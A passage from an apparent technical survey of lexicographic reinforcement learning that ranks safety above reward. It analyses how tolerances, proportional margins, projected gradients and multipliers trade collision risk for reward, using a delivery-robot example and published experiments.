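Designers therefore distinguish a local tolerance, which applies to one decision, from a global tolerance, which applies to the whole run. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, set

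local tolerance = (1 − γ) × global tolerance

where γ is the discount factor. The formula follows from adding up the most that the agent can give up at each step. If it gives up τ at every decision, the discounted total is

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ / (1 − γ)

so a local tolerance of (1 − γ) times the global one keeps the total within the global limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the local tolerance is 1% of the global one. Li and Czarnecki give the same bound for their method.

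A collision probability is not discounted, so γ is 1 and the formula gives a local tolerance of zero, which is strict priority again, with the same difficulties. If the run has at most N decisions, the designer can instead divide the global tolerance by N. For the ten junctions, a global tolerance of 0.012 gives a local tolerance of 0.0012.

With that local tolerance, the robot takes the slow road at every junction, although it could have taken one fast road and still kept its total risk within 0.012. Equal shares are too strict because they don't let the agent save its risk allowance for the decision where it gains the most. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the tolerances that satisfy the guarantee of Wray and colleagues are generally too tight to express what users want. With a discount factor of 0.99, a traveller who accepts a 20% delay overall would accept only 0.2% at each decision. They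 add that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, ignored the limit. That gives up the guarantee, but Pineda and colleagues argue that the algorithm can still be useful in practice.

### Proportional tolerances and rounding

A fixed tolerance requires the designer to know the scale of the values. If that is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a fixed proportion of the highest value:

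τ = σ · |max Q(s, a)|, with σ between 0 and 1

In their experiments σ ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. (The formula they give for the experiments omits the absolute value, probably by oversight. If the highest value were negative, the tolerance would be too, and even the best action would fail.)

A proportional tolerance suits objectives whose values stay well away from zero, but the best safety values are usually close to zero. With σ at 0.05, the robot's tolerance is 0.0005 when the safest route has a collision probability of 0.010. If that probability were 0.0001, the tolerance would be 0.000005. If it were zero, the tolerance would also be zero, and the agent would compare values strictly. With a fixed number of trips, the standard error of a small probability is roughly proportional to the probability's square root. When the collision probability falls from 0.010 to 0.0001, the tolerance therefore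 shrinks by a factor of 100, but the standard error shrinks only by a factor of about 10.

Skalse and colleagues suggest storing Q-values as low-precision floating-point numbers, which also creates a tolerance. This tolerance is roughly proportional to the size of the values, rather than fixed as it is when rounding to a set number of decimals, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

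The effect depends on how the designer writes the safety value. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, numbers near 0.010 are about 0.00006 apart, much less than the robot's standard error of 0.001. Storing collision probabilities in this format would therefore almost never create a tie between A and B. If the designer stores the probability of a safe trip instead, the values are 0.990 for A and B and 0.988 for C. Numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart in this format, so all three routes round to 0.98828 and the robot would take C. The two probabilities contain the same information, but storing the second gives a tolerance roughly 64 times as large.

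Rounding divides the scale into fixed intervals, whereas a tolerance below the best action is measured from that action's value. Rounding can therefore separate nearly identical values, but it makes equality transitive, and removing one action can't change how two others compare.

### Excluding actions from a continuous range

The procedures above examine each action in turn, which is impossible if the actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case by restricting the policy. Every action it takes must satisfy

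max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε

Rietz and colleagues count an action as close enough if its value for the safety task is at most ε below that of the best action. The agent first learns the safety task without restrictions, then learns the reward task using only these actions, which they call the indifference space of the safety task.

Their method gives each action a single score. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the action satisfies the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

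ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

Since ln 1 is 0, the score of a permitted action equals its reward value. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so no reward can make up for failing the condition. The score ignores differences in safety among permitted actions and gives all forbidden actions the same value, so it doesn't conflict with Debreu's proof that no numerical function can represent the lexicographic order.

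The agent picks each permitted action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q₂ value. If ε rules out C, the robot takes B with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵), or about 98%, and A otherwise. Rietz and colleagues want this randomness, especially while the agent learns the safety task, because an agent that settled on a single safe action would discover few others to choose from in the reward task.

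When actions are continuous, the agent cannot list the permitted ones, so it generates candidates from the policy it learned for safety, which mostly proposes actions with high safety values. It discards the candidates that fail the condition and chooses among the rest according to Q₂.

Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that ε can be hard to choose because it is on the scale of the learned Q-values. Those values include a bonus for the randomness of later actions, so an ε of 0.001 does not mean one extra collision per thousand trips. They advise looking at the Q-values in a few important states and choosing an ε that excludes unwanted actions. This assumes that the designer can recognise an unsafe action in those states and that the same ε also works in the other states.

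### Projected gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The agent repeatedly estimates the gradient of an objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that objective fastest, and takes a step in that direction. With two objectives there are two gradients, and a step that raises reward may lower safety.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, look for the permitted step direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. A direction d is permitted if, for each objective,

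g · d ≥ −ε

where g is the objective's gradient and g · d is the rate at which the objective changes in direction d. By default ε is zero. Suppose the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the reward gradient is (1, −0.5). Following the reward gradient would lower safety at a rate of 0.5. With ε at zero, the closest permitted direction is (1, 0), which leaves safety unchanged to a first approximation. With ε at 0.1 it is (1, −0.1).

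This ε limits how much the agent gives up at each update relative to the current policy, rather than the safest one found so far, so small losses can accumulate. With a step size of 0.01 and ε at 0.001, one update can raise the robot's collision probability by about 0.00001. After 1,000 such updates, the probability could have doubled from 0.010 to 0.020.

Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using thresholds that need prior knowledge and repeated tuning, and setting ε to zero avoids both. But a step can still cause some loss, because a gradient is accurate only for very small steps. Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, and a safety score of −(x² + y²)/2. At x = 1 and y = 0, the score is −0.5 and the gradient points towards the origin, so moving at right angles to it should leave the score unchanged. But a step of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.005, to −0.505, and a step of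 0.01 lowers it by a hundredth of that amount.

Tercan and Prabhu address this by requiring each step to point slightly towards greater safety. The permitted directions form a cone around the safety gradient, and each step must be within 90° − Δ of that gradient. They set Δ to 2 degrees in a test on two simple functions. In the example above, a step of 0.1 tilted by 2 degrees lowers the score to about −0.5015, and a tilt of 3 degrees raises it slightly. Longer steps need a larger tilt. Δ is therefore the opposite of a tolerance, because it requires some improvement in safety to cover the error of a finite step.

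Their method sets the tolerance with a threshold on each objective except the last. The agent improves safety until it meets the threshold, then improves reward while protecting safety with the cone. An optional setting removes that protection while safety exceeds its threshold by more than a buffer b, so the agent can trade the surplus for reward. With a larger b, the protection returns sooner as safety falls. They set b to zero in their experiments.

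Qiu and colleagues give a step-size limit within which improvement is guaranteed. For each objective, the limit is proportional to g · d, the rate at which the step raises that objective. When reward conflicts with safety and ε is zero, the closest permitted direction usually makes g · d exactly zero for safety, as in the example with (1, 0). The limit is then also zero, so the guarantee covers no actual step.

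Another feature of Qiu and colleagues' method may repair some of the loss. At each update, the method picks a priority level at random and ignores all objectives below it. With two objectives, about half of the updates follow the safety gradient alone. They introduced this to keep training from stalling when the permitted directions leave no room for progress.

Noise also affects these methods. The agent estimates both gradients from a limited number of runs, so it can misjudge whether a step lowers safety. Tercan and Prabhu note that their algorithm might be sensitive to such errors.

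### Learned weights on safety

Skalse and colleagues also have a policy-gradient method, which measures the margin from the best safety level the agent has learned. Write J₁ and J₂ for the policy's expected return on safety and reward, and k₁ for the value of J₁ when safety training has converged. The agent then solves

maximise J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

If the best collision probability the agent has found is 0.010 and τ is 0.001, it can seek reward as long as its collision probability stays at or below 0.011. Unlike the projection of Qiu and colleagues, this constraint has a fixed reference point, so losses cannot keep accumulating once the agent satisfies it. But the reference point comes from safety training, so if that training stalls at 0.015, the limit becomes 0.016.

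The agent enforces the constraint with a multiplier λ, which is a weight on safety. It moves the policy's parameters along

(gradient of J₂) + λ × (gradient of J₁)

and after each step it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (k₁ − τ − J₁))

where η is a small learning rate. While the collision probability is above 0.011, the bracket is positive and λ grows, so safety has more influence on the next step. Below 0.011, λ shrinks towards zero. The method needs a positive τ because its theory requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and no policy can be safer than the safest one. In practice, Skalse and colleagues reduce τ as learning proceeds.

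They don't wait for safety training to finish before starting on reward. The agent trains both at once, with a much smaller learning rate for reward. If β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for safety and reward, each update adds

(β₁ + λβ₂) × (gradient of J₁) + β₂ × (gradient of J₂)

to the parameters. This is a weighted sum, in which safety has a weight of β₁/β₂ + λ relative to reward. With β₁ at 0.01, β₂ at 0.0001 and λ at 50, the relative weight is 150. Skalse and colleagues require β₂ to shrink faster than β₁, so the relative weight grows without limit as training continues. At any given update, though, it is finite.

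*LexiSafe*, the offline method, also uses a multiplier. It first minimises cost, its measure of unsafe behaviour, and then maximises reward while keeping cost within a budget κ. If the designer sets κ slightly above the lowest cost from the first stage, it works as a tolerance. If κ comes from an outside requirement, it is a threshold. In the second stage, the agent in effect maximises

reward − λ × (cost − κ)

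where the algorithm learns λ during training. The developers describe the method as strictly hierarchical, but λ is an explicit finite weight on cost. For the delivery robot, with collision probability as the cost, λ would be the reward that offsets one expected collision. C offers 11 more units of reward than B and 0.002 more expected collisions, so the two score equally when λ is 5,500. At 5,000 the robot would prefer C, and at 6,000 it would prefer B.

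## What trade between safety and reward does a tolerance permit?

LexiSafe's multiplier is an explicit exchange rate between safety and reward. At 5,500 units of reward per expected collision, the delivery robot is indifferent between routes B and C. A tolerance also lets the robot give up some safety for reward, but it doesn't specify a rate. No finite rate describes how the robot makes a single decision, so strict priority has not become an ordinary trade at that level. A whole policy does have a rate, but it depends on the available routes and the designer does not choose it.

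### One decision at a time

Suppose the robot knows the true collision probabilities and uses a tolerance of 0.001. It can take route B, with a collision probability of 0.010 and a reward of 9, or one alternative:

| Alternative to B | Extra risk | Extra reward | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.0109, reward 9.01 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | the alternative |
| Risk 0.0111, reward 20 million | 0.0011 | about 20 million | B |

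In the first case the robot accepts extra risk for about 11 units of reward per expected collision. In the second it refuses extra risk that would bring about 18 billion units per expected collision. No fixed weight on safety explains both choices, because it would have to be at most 11 and at least 18 billion. The robot chooses by reward alone when the difference in safety is within the margin, and by safety alone otherwise.

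Researchers introduced the margin to loosen a strict order, which Wray and colleagues consider too rigid because it rules out "a large cost reduction for taking a minimal risk". A tolerance permits that trade, but it also lets the robot take the largest risk within the margin for a trivial gain. At 1,000 trips a day, the alternative in the first row causes an extra collision nearly every day and earns 10 extra units of reward.

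This hardly matters in the application that Wray and colleagues had in mind, which is planning car journeys. Their model allows up to ten seconds of extra expected travel time in order to use roads where the car can drive itself, and few drivers would mind losing ten seconds, however little they gained in return. A tolerance suits an objective on which small differences are unimportant, which is rarely true of the probability of serious injury.

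Rietz and colleagues remark that it is unclear what single reward function the earlier tolerance methods maximise. Their own score is one answer for a single decision. It bans actions outside the margin but includes no weight on safety.

### The price of risk for a whole policy

The policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues applies the tolerance to the policy as a whole, so only the overall collision probability has to stay within τ of the lowest achievable one. A policy may choose at random, so suppose the robot takes C with probability p and B otherwise. (A can't help, because B is equally safe and earns more.) Then

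collision probability = 0.010 + 0.002p

expected reward = 9 + 11p

The limit is 0.010 + τ, so p can be at most τ/0.002. For any τ between 0 and 0.002, the best expected reward is therefore

9 + 11 × τ/0.002 = 9 + 5,500τ

With a tolerance of 0.001, the robot takes C on half its trips and earns 14.5 on average. Each further 0.0001 of tolerance adds 0.55 to its average reward, which is again 5,500 units of reward per expected collision.

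The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same number. It replaces the limit with a charge of λ units of reward for each unit of collision probability above the limit, and a payment at the same rate for any probability below it:

L = reward − λ × (collision probability − 0.010 − τ)

For the three routes, L is

- A: 5 + λτ
- B: 9 + λτ
- C: 20 − 0.002λ + λτ

A policy within the limit has no net penalty, so its L is at least as high as its reward. For any λ, the highest L among the three routes is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every permitted policy. The tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes this highest L. When λ is below 5,500, C has the highest L, which falls as λ rises if τ is less than 0.002. When λ is above 5,500, B has the highest L, which rises with λ. The bound is therefore lowest at λ = 5,500, where it equals 9 + 5,500τ, and the mixture of B and C achieves it.

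Such a multiplier is called a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines it as the value of one additional unit of a constrained resource, which here is permitted risk. A shadow price generally predicts the effect of small changes only, but the robot's is exact up to a τ of 0.002 because risk and reward both change in proportion to p. Beyond 0.002, the shadow price is zero because the robot already takes C on every trip, so more tolerance adds no reward.

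Under strict priority (τ = 0), any λ of 5,500 or more gives the correct reward of 9.

The same reasoning applies to agents that make long sequences of decisions. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses the multiplier to analyse how the best long-run reward varies with the cost budget, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) does so for several budgets, each with its own multiplier. If a budget's multiplier is λ, relaxing that budget by ε raises the best reward by at most λε.

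### Who sets the price

The designer chose the tolerance, but the figure of 5,500 came from the routes. If C's reward changes and everything else stays the same, so does the price:

| Reward on C | Reward gained per expected collision | Share of trips on C with τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 5,500 | 50% |
| 31 | 11,000 | 50% |

The robot behaves identically in all three cases. It uses its whole risk allowance whether it gains 11,000 units per expected collision or 100. A designer who thought a collision was as bad as losing 3,000 units would want the robot to refuse C in the first case, but a tolerance cannot express that preference.

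With more routes, the reward gained per unit of extra tolerance also depends on how much tolerance the robot already has. Suppose a route D has a collision probability of 0.011 and a reward of 16. Moving from B to D gains 7 units of reward for 0.001 of risk, and moving from D to C gains 4 units for another 0.001. The rate is then 7,000 for tolerances below 0.001, 4,000 between 0.001 and 0.002, and zero above 0.002. It never rises as the tolerance grows, because the robot first takes the risks that add the most reward per unit of risk.

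A weighted sum with a safety weight of 5,500 would not reproduce the robot's behaviour either. B, C and every mixture of them score the same at that weight, so the sum does not favour the mixture that takes C half the time. At any other weight, the robot would take the same route on every trip.

Wray and colleagues prove more generally that a weighted sum of objectives cannot always produce the best policy under a lexicographic order. However, their counterexample has no tolerance, and it relies on ranking the first objective higher in some states and the second higher in others, so it does not apply to a robot that always ranks safety first.

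### Whether the robot may toss a coin

The robot can trade safety for reward at this rate only because it can randomise. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein give a minimal example with two paths to a goal in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, for an expected second cost of 0.7. A policy that doesn't randomise must always take the upper path, at a second cost of 1.

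If the delivery robot could not randomise, it would take B when τ is below 0.002 and C when τ is 0.002 or higher. Its reward would jump from 9 to 20 at that threshold and stay constant on either side.

A designer might still prefer a policy without randomness. When the randomising robot takes route C, its collision probability is 0.012, which exceeds the limit of 0.011 set by a τ of 0.001. Only the average over its coin tosses stays within the limit. Miura and colleagues acknowledge that policies without randomness can be useful when people need to interpret them. But they are harder to compute, because finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

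Applying the tolerance separately in each state also avoids randomness and takes much less computation. But Miura and colleagues note that this can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the same total tolerance.

### What noise does to the trade

So far the robot has known the true probabilities. Now suppose again that it has only estimates, with a standard error of 0.001 on each route, and that it applies the tolerance to a single choice among A, B and C:

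| Tolerance | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 7.3 |
| 0.001 | 22% | 66% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 0.002 | 7% | 60% | 33% | 12.4 |
| 0.003 | 1% | 35% | 63% | 15.9 |

Raising the tolerance τ makes the robot less likely to discard a route that is just as safe as the best one, but more likely to accept a route that is less safe. Routes A and B are equally safe, but if τ is small, noise can push B's estimate more than τ above A's, and the robot then discards B. With a tolerance of 0.001, the two estimates are within τ of each other only 52% of the time. At 0.003 they are within τ about 97% of the time, but the robot takes the less safe route C on 63% of its trips.

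Average reward is a poor guide to which tolerance is right. At a tolerance of 0.001, it is 9.3, slightly more than the 9 that a strict-priority robot would earn with the true values. But noise still makes the robot lose 4 units on each of the 22% of trips where it takes A, and it makes up for this loss on the 11% where it takes C. Compared with always taking B, it gains about 0.35 units of reward for about 0.00023 of extra collision risk. That is roughly 1,500 units per expected collision, well short of the 5,500 it could have gained with the true values.

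Both errors become rare only if the gap is large compared with the noise. Suppose the designer wants A and B to stay within the tolerance of each other at least 95% of the time and C to pass at most 5% of the time. The tolerance must again be about 2.8 standard errors for the first requirement, and C's gap must exceed it by another 2.3 for the second, so the gap has to be about 5.1 standard errors. For C's gap of 0.002, this means roughly 67,000 trips on each route and a tolerance of about 0.0011.

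That calculation relies on knowing the gap. If a route's true gap equals the tolerance, more data will not settle whether the route passes. In the table, this is the case when the tolerance is 0.002. C then passes only if its error is the lowest of the three, which happens about a third of the time and would still do so after a million trips per route. Strict priority was unstable where two routes tie on safety, and the tolerance has moved the instability to where they differ by exactly τ. The robot's reward still jumps between 9 and 20 at that point.

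Skalse and colleagues mention the same possibility for their algorithm. If one action is exactly τ less safe than the safest action and has a higher reward, the agent's policy might switch between the two forever. They consider this unlikely, and an exact match would be a coincidence. But a gap close to τ causes the same switching until the agent has enough data to distinguish the gap from τ, which can take a very long time if they are very close.

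### How losses add up

An agent that makes many decisions can use its tolerance at every one of them. A lemma by Skalse and colleagues limits the total loss. Let π be the safest policy and π′ another policy. Suppose that in every state the action of π′ has a safety Q-value, calculated under π, no more than τ below the best. Then the expected discounted safety return of π′ is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

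below that of π. This is the bound behind the local tolerances of Wray and colleagues.

The proof changes one policy into the other a step at a time:

1. Start with an agent that follows π throughout.
2. Let it take its first action from π′ and then return to π. This costs at most τ.
3. Let it take its first two actions from π′ and then return to π. The second action also costs at most τ, but it comes one step later, so the extra loss is at most γτ.
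4. Continue in the same way. The losses add up to at most τ/(1 − γ).

(In the published proof the two policies have changed places, evidently by a slip.)

No bound smaller than τ/(1 − γ) holds in general. In a problem with one state and two actions, suppose the first action gives a reward of τ, the second gives none, and both lead back to the same state. An agent that always takes the second action gives up τ at every step, so its total discounted loss is exactly τ/(1 − γ).

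With a τ of 0.001 and a γ of 0.99, the total loss can therefore be 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance. Without discounting, if the robot passes 100 junctions and accepts 0.001 of added collision risk at each, its added chance of a collision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The two figures are close because a discount factor of 0.99 gives an endless run the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps.

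Over longer runs, the chance of a collision rises to about 63% after 1,000 junctions and above 99% after 5,000. The discounted loss still never exceeds 0.1, because a collision at the 500th junction counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. A designer who discounts safety could therefore have a valid guarantee on discounted loss for a robot that is almost certain to crash eventually. Without discounting, the corresponding bound for N decisions is Nτ, which is uninformative once N reaches 1/τ.

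### What holds for a learning agent

Skalse and colleagues use the lemma to prove a guarantee for their learning algorithm that holds for any positive tolerance. This guarantee is weaker than their main convergence theorem, but it doesn't require the designer to know the gaps. The main theorem applies only to very small tolerances and strict priority. Tercan and Prabhu describe the method as limited in the same way, but the weaker guarantee also covers larger tolerances.

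The guarantee is that, as learning goes on, the agent's shortfalls in safety and reward against the strict-priority policy each fall to τ/(1 − γ) or less. The safety bound follows from the lemma, because the tolerance doesn't affect the safety updates in the Q-learning rule and the safety values converge to the true ones.

Once the safety values are accurate enough, a tolerance lets through every action that ties for safest, and perhaps some that are less safe. The agent can still choose any action strict priority would allow, so the highest reward value it finds can't be lower. It can still lose a little reward if it applies a tolerance to reward as well. If the update and the action selection use different tolerances, the update's tolerance must eventually be no larger than the other.

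The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it does not cover approximation error. The lemma can be adapted if the size of that error is known. Suppose every estimated safety value is within Λ of the true one. An action that passes the filter can then be up to τ + 2Λ below the best, since its own value may be too high by Λ and the best action's too low by Λ. The bound becomes

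(τ + 2Λ) / (1 − γ)

When the tolerance τ and the estimation error Λ are both 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the possible loss is 0.3, compared with 0.1 if the estimates were exact. Reducing the tolerance to zero would still leave a possible loss of 0.2, which comes from the estimation error.

Skalse and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't extend to a third objective without further assumptions. Suppose the delivery company ranks undamaged parcels third, after safety and reward, and the robot uses a tolerance of 0.001 for each:

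| Route | Collision probability | Reward | Parcels undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0100 | 9.00 | 99% |
| E | 0.0105 | 9.01 | 0% |

Strict priority takes B on safety alone. With the tolerance, E passes the safety filter because it is only 0.0005 riskier. E then eliminates B on reward, because B's 9.00 is more than 0.001 below E's 9.01. The robot takes E without comparing the routes on parcels, and destroys all of them. Both parts of the guarantee still hold, since the robot gave up very little safety and gained some reward. Admitting more routes improved the second objective by raising the best available reward, but this also raised the reward B needed to stay in contention. A newly admitted route can have a higher reward and still do worse on the third objective, because nothing connects the two.

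### Preferences that go in a circle

A tolerance can also make an agent's choices inconsistent with one another. Take the three roads from the discussion of tolerances below the best action, and give them rewards:

| Road | Collision probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.0108 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.0116 | 7 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, roads 1 and 2 count as equally safe, so the robot prefers road 2, which has the higher reward. Roads 2 and 3 also count as equally safe, so it prefers road 3 to road 2 for the same reason. But road 3 is 0.0016 riskier than road 1, which exceeds the tolerance, so it prefers road 1 to road 3. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity, which strict priority without a tolerance satisfies.

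The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied comparisons of this kind in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His example was a row of several hundred cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Someone who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them and still prefer the first cup to the last. Luce called such an ordering a semiorder. In the simplest version, one option is strictly better than another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed margin.

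Strict preference is transitive in a semiorder, although indifference is not. If one option beats a second by more than the margin, and the second beats a third by more than the margin, the first beats the third by even more. Safety with a tolerance therefore never produces a cycle by itself. On safety alone, the robot prefers road 1 to road 3 and is indifferent between the two roads in each of the other pairs. The cycle appears only when reward decides those pairs.

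Amos Tversky named the combined rule a lexicographic semiorder in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and looked for it in people. He offered them gambles in which a higher prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning, and displayed the chances so that neighbouring ones were hard to tell apart. Several participants, whom he had selected for this tendency, chose the higher prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were far apart, which produced cycles like the robot's.

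The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose each road requires a permit, and the robot holds the permit for road 1. A seller offers to exchange it for road 2's permit if the robot gives up 0.1 units of reward. The robot accepts, since road 2 yields 1 more unit and the two roads count as equally safe. For the same reason, it gives up another 0.1 to exchange road 2's permit for road 3's. But road 3 is riskier than road 1 by more than the tolerance, so the robot will give up any amount of reward to get road 1's permit back. It then has its original permit and less reward, and the seller can repeat the cycle.

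In the standard version of the argument, the agent loses a small amount in each round. Here there is no limit on how much reward it can lose in the last round, because no amount of reward can outweigh a safety difference larger than the margin.

The pump depends on the robot treating each offer in isolation. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance. When it holds road 2's permit, it can predict that accepting road 3's would lead it to buy back road 1's at a high fee. It therefore compares two outcomes: keeping road 2, for a reward of 5.9 after the first fee, or ending on road 1, for a reward of less than 5. The safety difference between them is within the tolerance, so it chooses the higher reward and keeps road 2. It has paid one fee and gained from the exchange. An agent that learns values over whole sequences of decisions may be able to look ahead in this way, but only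 for offers that its training covered.

### Two ways to avoid the cycle

When all three roads are open, the filter that measures from the best available action keeps roads 1 and 2, then takes road 2 for its higher reward. It compares each road with the best one instead of comparing the roads in pairs, so it reaches a definite choice from any set of roads, and the robot cannot cycle among them within a single decision. If the robot sees only two roads at a time, the filter makes the same three choices as before, and the seller can still exploit them.

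The drawback of this method is menu dependence: the robot's choice between two roads can change when a third one closes. If road 1 closes, road 3 passes the filter, and the robot switches to it from road 2, although it was not using road 1. Someone who wanted the robot on the most dangerous road could put it there by closing the safest one. Menu dependence has some justification, because having a safer road available is a reason to regard the extra risk on road 3 as avoidable. But this doesn't justify the switch from road 2 to road 3, since road 2 is still open and still safer.

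Adding an option that is perfectly safe but useless has an even larger effect. Suppose the robot can stay in the depot, with zero collision probability and zero reward. With a tolerance of 0.001, the robot now rules out routes A, B and C and never makes a delivery. For the robot to choose B, the tolerance must be at least 0.010 but less than 0.012, and it then works as a fixed limit on risk. Removing the depot option also restores deliveries, but the robot would then have to drive even in a blizzard.

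Applying the tolerance to the whole policy reduces this problem in a fixed environment, because the agent chooses once from all the policies. The problem returns whenever a change in the environment makes a policy possible or impossible.

The other method sorts collision probabilities into fixed bins, as rounding does. If the bins are 0.001 wide and start at 0.010, roads 1 and 2 share a bin and road 3 is in the next one. The robot then ranks road 2 first, road 1 second and road 3 last, whichever roads are open.

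However, the designer has to decide where the bins begin, and nothing about the roads makes one place better than another. If every edge moves down by 0.0005, the three roads fall into three different bins, and the robot takes road 1 instead of road 2. Noise also matters most at an edge. If the true probabilities of two routes both lie exactly on an edge, their estimates will fall into different bins about half the time, however many trips the robot makes.

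Every tolerance rule faces this choice. If a rule treated any two roads within 0.001 of each other as equally safe, whatever other roads were open, and also kept equality transitive, it could treat very different roads as equally safe. For example, in a series of roads with collision probabilities from 0.010 to 0.9, each less than 0.001 above the one before, the rule would treat each road as equal to the next and therefore the first as equal to the last. The robot would then accept a 90% chance of a collision for one more unit of reward. Bins prevent this by separating some neighbouring roads, and a margin below the best road prevents it by letting the other open roads affect the comparison.

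## How well do these algorithms keep the priority in experiments?

The results are mixed. In simple tasks, agents with a tolerance usually learn fairly safe policies. But some give up safety they could have kept, and some give up reward without becoming safer. In the hardest task, no agent learned to be safe.

An experiment fully checks the priority only if it measures how far the agent's safety falls short of the best achievable and whether the agent then collects the reward still available at that level of safety. Both checks require knowing the best policy, which is usually possible only in small test problems.

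### Three tasks with a safety cost

Skalse and colleagues tested their agents in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. In CartSafe, the agent earns more reward the higher it keeps a pole on a moving cart, and it incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. In GridNav, it crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. In Intersection, it drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision.

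One agent learns Q-values with a neural network, using a tolerance of 0.1% of the highest value in CartSafe and 5% in the other two tasks. Two others use policy gradients. The baselines are three constrained algorithms: RCPO, which limits average cost; AproPO, which keeps both cost and reward within set ranges; and VaR_AC, which limits the chance of a high cost.

| Task | Value-based agent | Policy-gradient agents | Constrained algorithms |
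|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | fairly safe, with the most reward of the safer agents | fairly safe, with less reward | RCPO and AproPO fairly safe, VaR_AC not |
| GridNav | safest, but no reward | about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC, with the most reward | AproPO poor on both |
| Intersection | about as many collisions as a random agent | the same | the same |

The plots show average cost as well as average reward, so losses on the first objective are visible. But the costs are not fully comparable across algorithms, because RCPO was allowed an average cost of up to 10 in CartSafe and gained nothing by going lower, while the lexicographic agents had to minimize it.

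CartSafe is the most informative of the three because some policies there earn a high reward without leaving the safe region. Strict priority therefore requires both zero cost and a high reward, which no lexicographic agent reliably achieved. The policy-gradient agents are good at staying in the safe region but earn little reward. Plots of the learned policies show that the value-based agent sometimes leaves the region. The tolerance is only 0.1%, so errors in the network's cost values seem a more likely cause than the tolerance, though the experiment does not separate the two.

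In GridNav, the value-based agent mostly stayed near its starting square. If its cost was truly lower, it did better under strict priority than every other agent, although Skalse and colleagues present its lack of reward as a failure. Because of the random moves, crossing the grid may always carry some extra risk, in which case strict priority requires staying put. Estimation noise could also explain the behavior. A proportional tolerance nearly vanishes when the best achievable cost is close to zero, so the agent may have been choosing moves based on tiny errors in its cost estimates.

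### When safety is too hard to learn

In Intersection, reward rose during training, although collisions stayed near the level of a random agent. Among the algorithms with a safety objective, one policy-gradient agent and RCPO earned the most reward, roughly matching agents that ignored collisions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms "fail gracefully", meaning that the agent still improves on the second objective if the first is too difficult.

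The same result may also show the priority failing. Suppose the car's network estimates the expected number of collisions at 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 for three actions. A 5% tolerance is 0.03 here, so all three are allowed and the car chooses by reward. That is correct if the three actions are about equally dangerous. But if the network hasn't learned to tell them apart, one may be far safer than the others, and the car still chooses by reward. The policy-gradient agents have a similar weakness, because their constraint permits random driving if their safety training stalls at that level.

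Which reading is right depends on whether a much safer policy existed, and the experiment doesn't settle that. If one did, the agents gave up a great deal of safety, but otherwise strict priority requires them to pursue reward. The constrained algorithms are little help as a comparison. RCPO's limit was an average cost of 1, so it had no effect on a policy that averaged less than one collision per run.

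If a designer put safety first because collisions injure people, an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions should probably stop and ask for help. None of these algorithms does that, because they can't distinguish a real near-tie from one that appears only because the agent hasn't learned enough.

### Changing the tolerance

Skalse and colleagues also trained the value-based agent in CartSafe with tolerances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They found that performance changes fairly gradually with the tolerance.

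An agent in CartSafe makes many decisions, and the gaps in value between its actions differ from one decision to the next. A slightly larger tolerance therefore changes only some of its choices, so the average over a run can change smoothly even though each choice switches abruptly. The delivery robot's reward jumped from 9 to 20 at a single value of the tolerance because the robot made only one decision, among three routes.

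The tolerances tested were also widely spaced. The smallest above zero was 0.2, so the test doesn't show what happens when the tolerance is just large enough to absorb noise. The test also kept the amount of noise fixed.

### Noise that moves values across a threshold

The effect of noise is easier to see in the Space Traders problem, because it has only nine deterministic policies and their true values are known. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to test methods that learn Q-values for several objectives. A trader travels from planet A to planet B and back, choosing one of three options for each leg. The indirect route always succeeds, the direct route is faster but succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The first objective is the probability of completing the round trip, with a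 threshold of 0.88, and the second is to minimise time.

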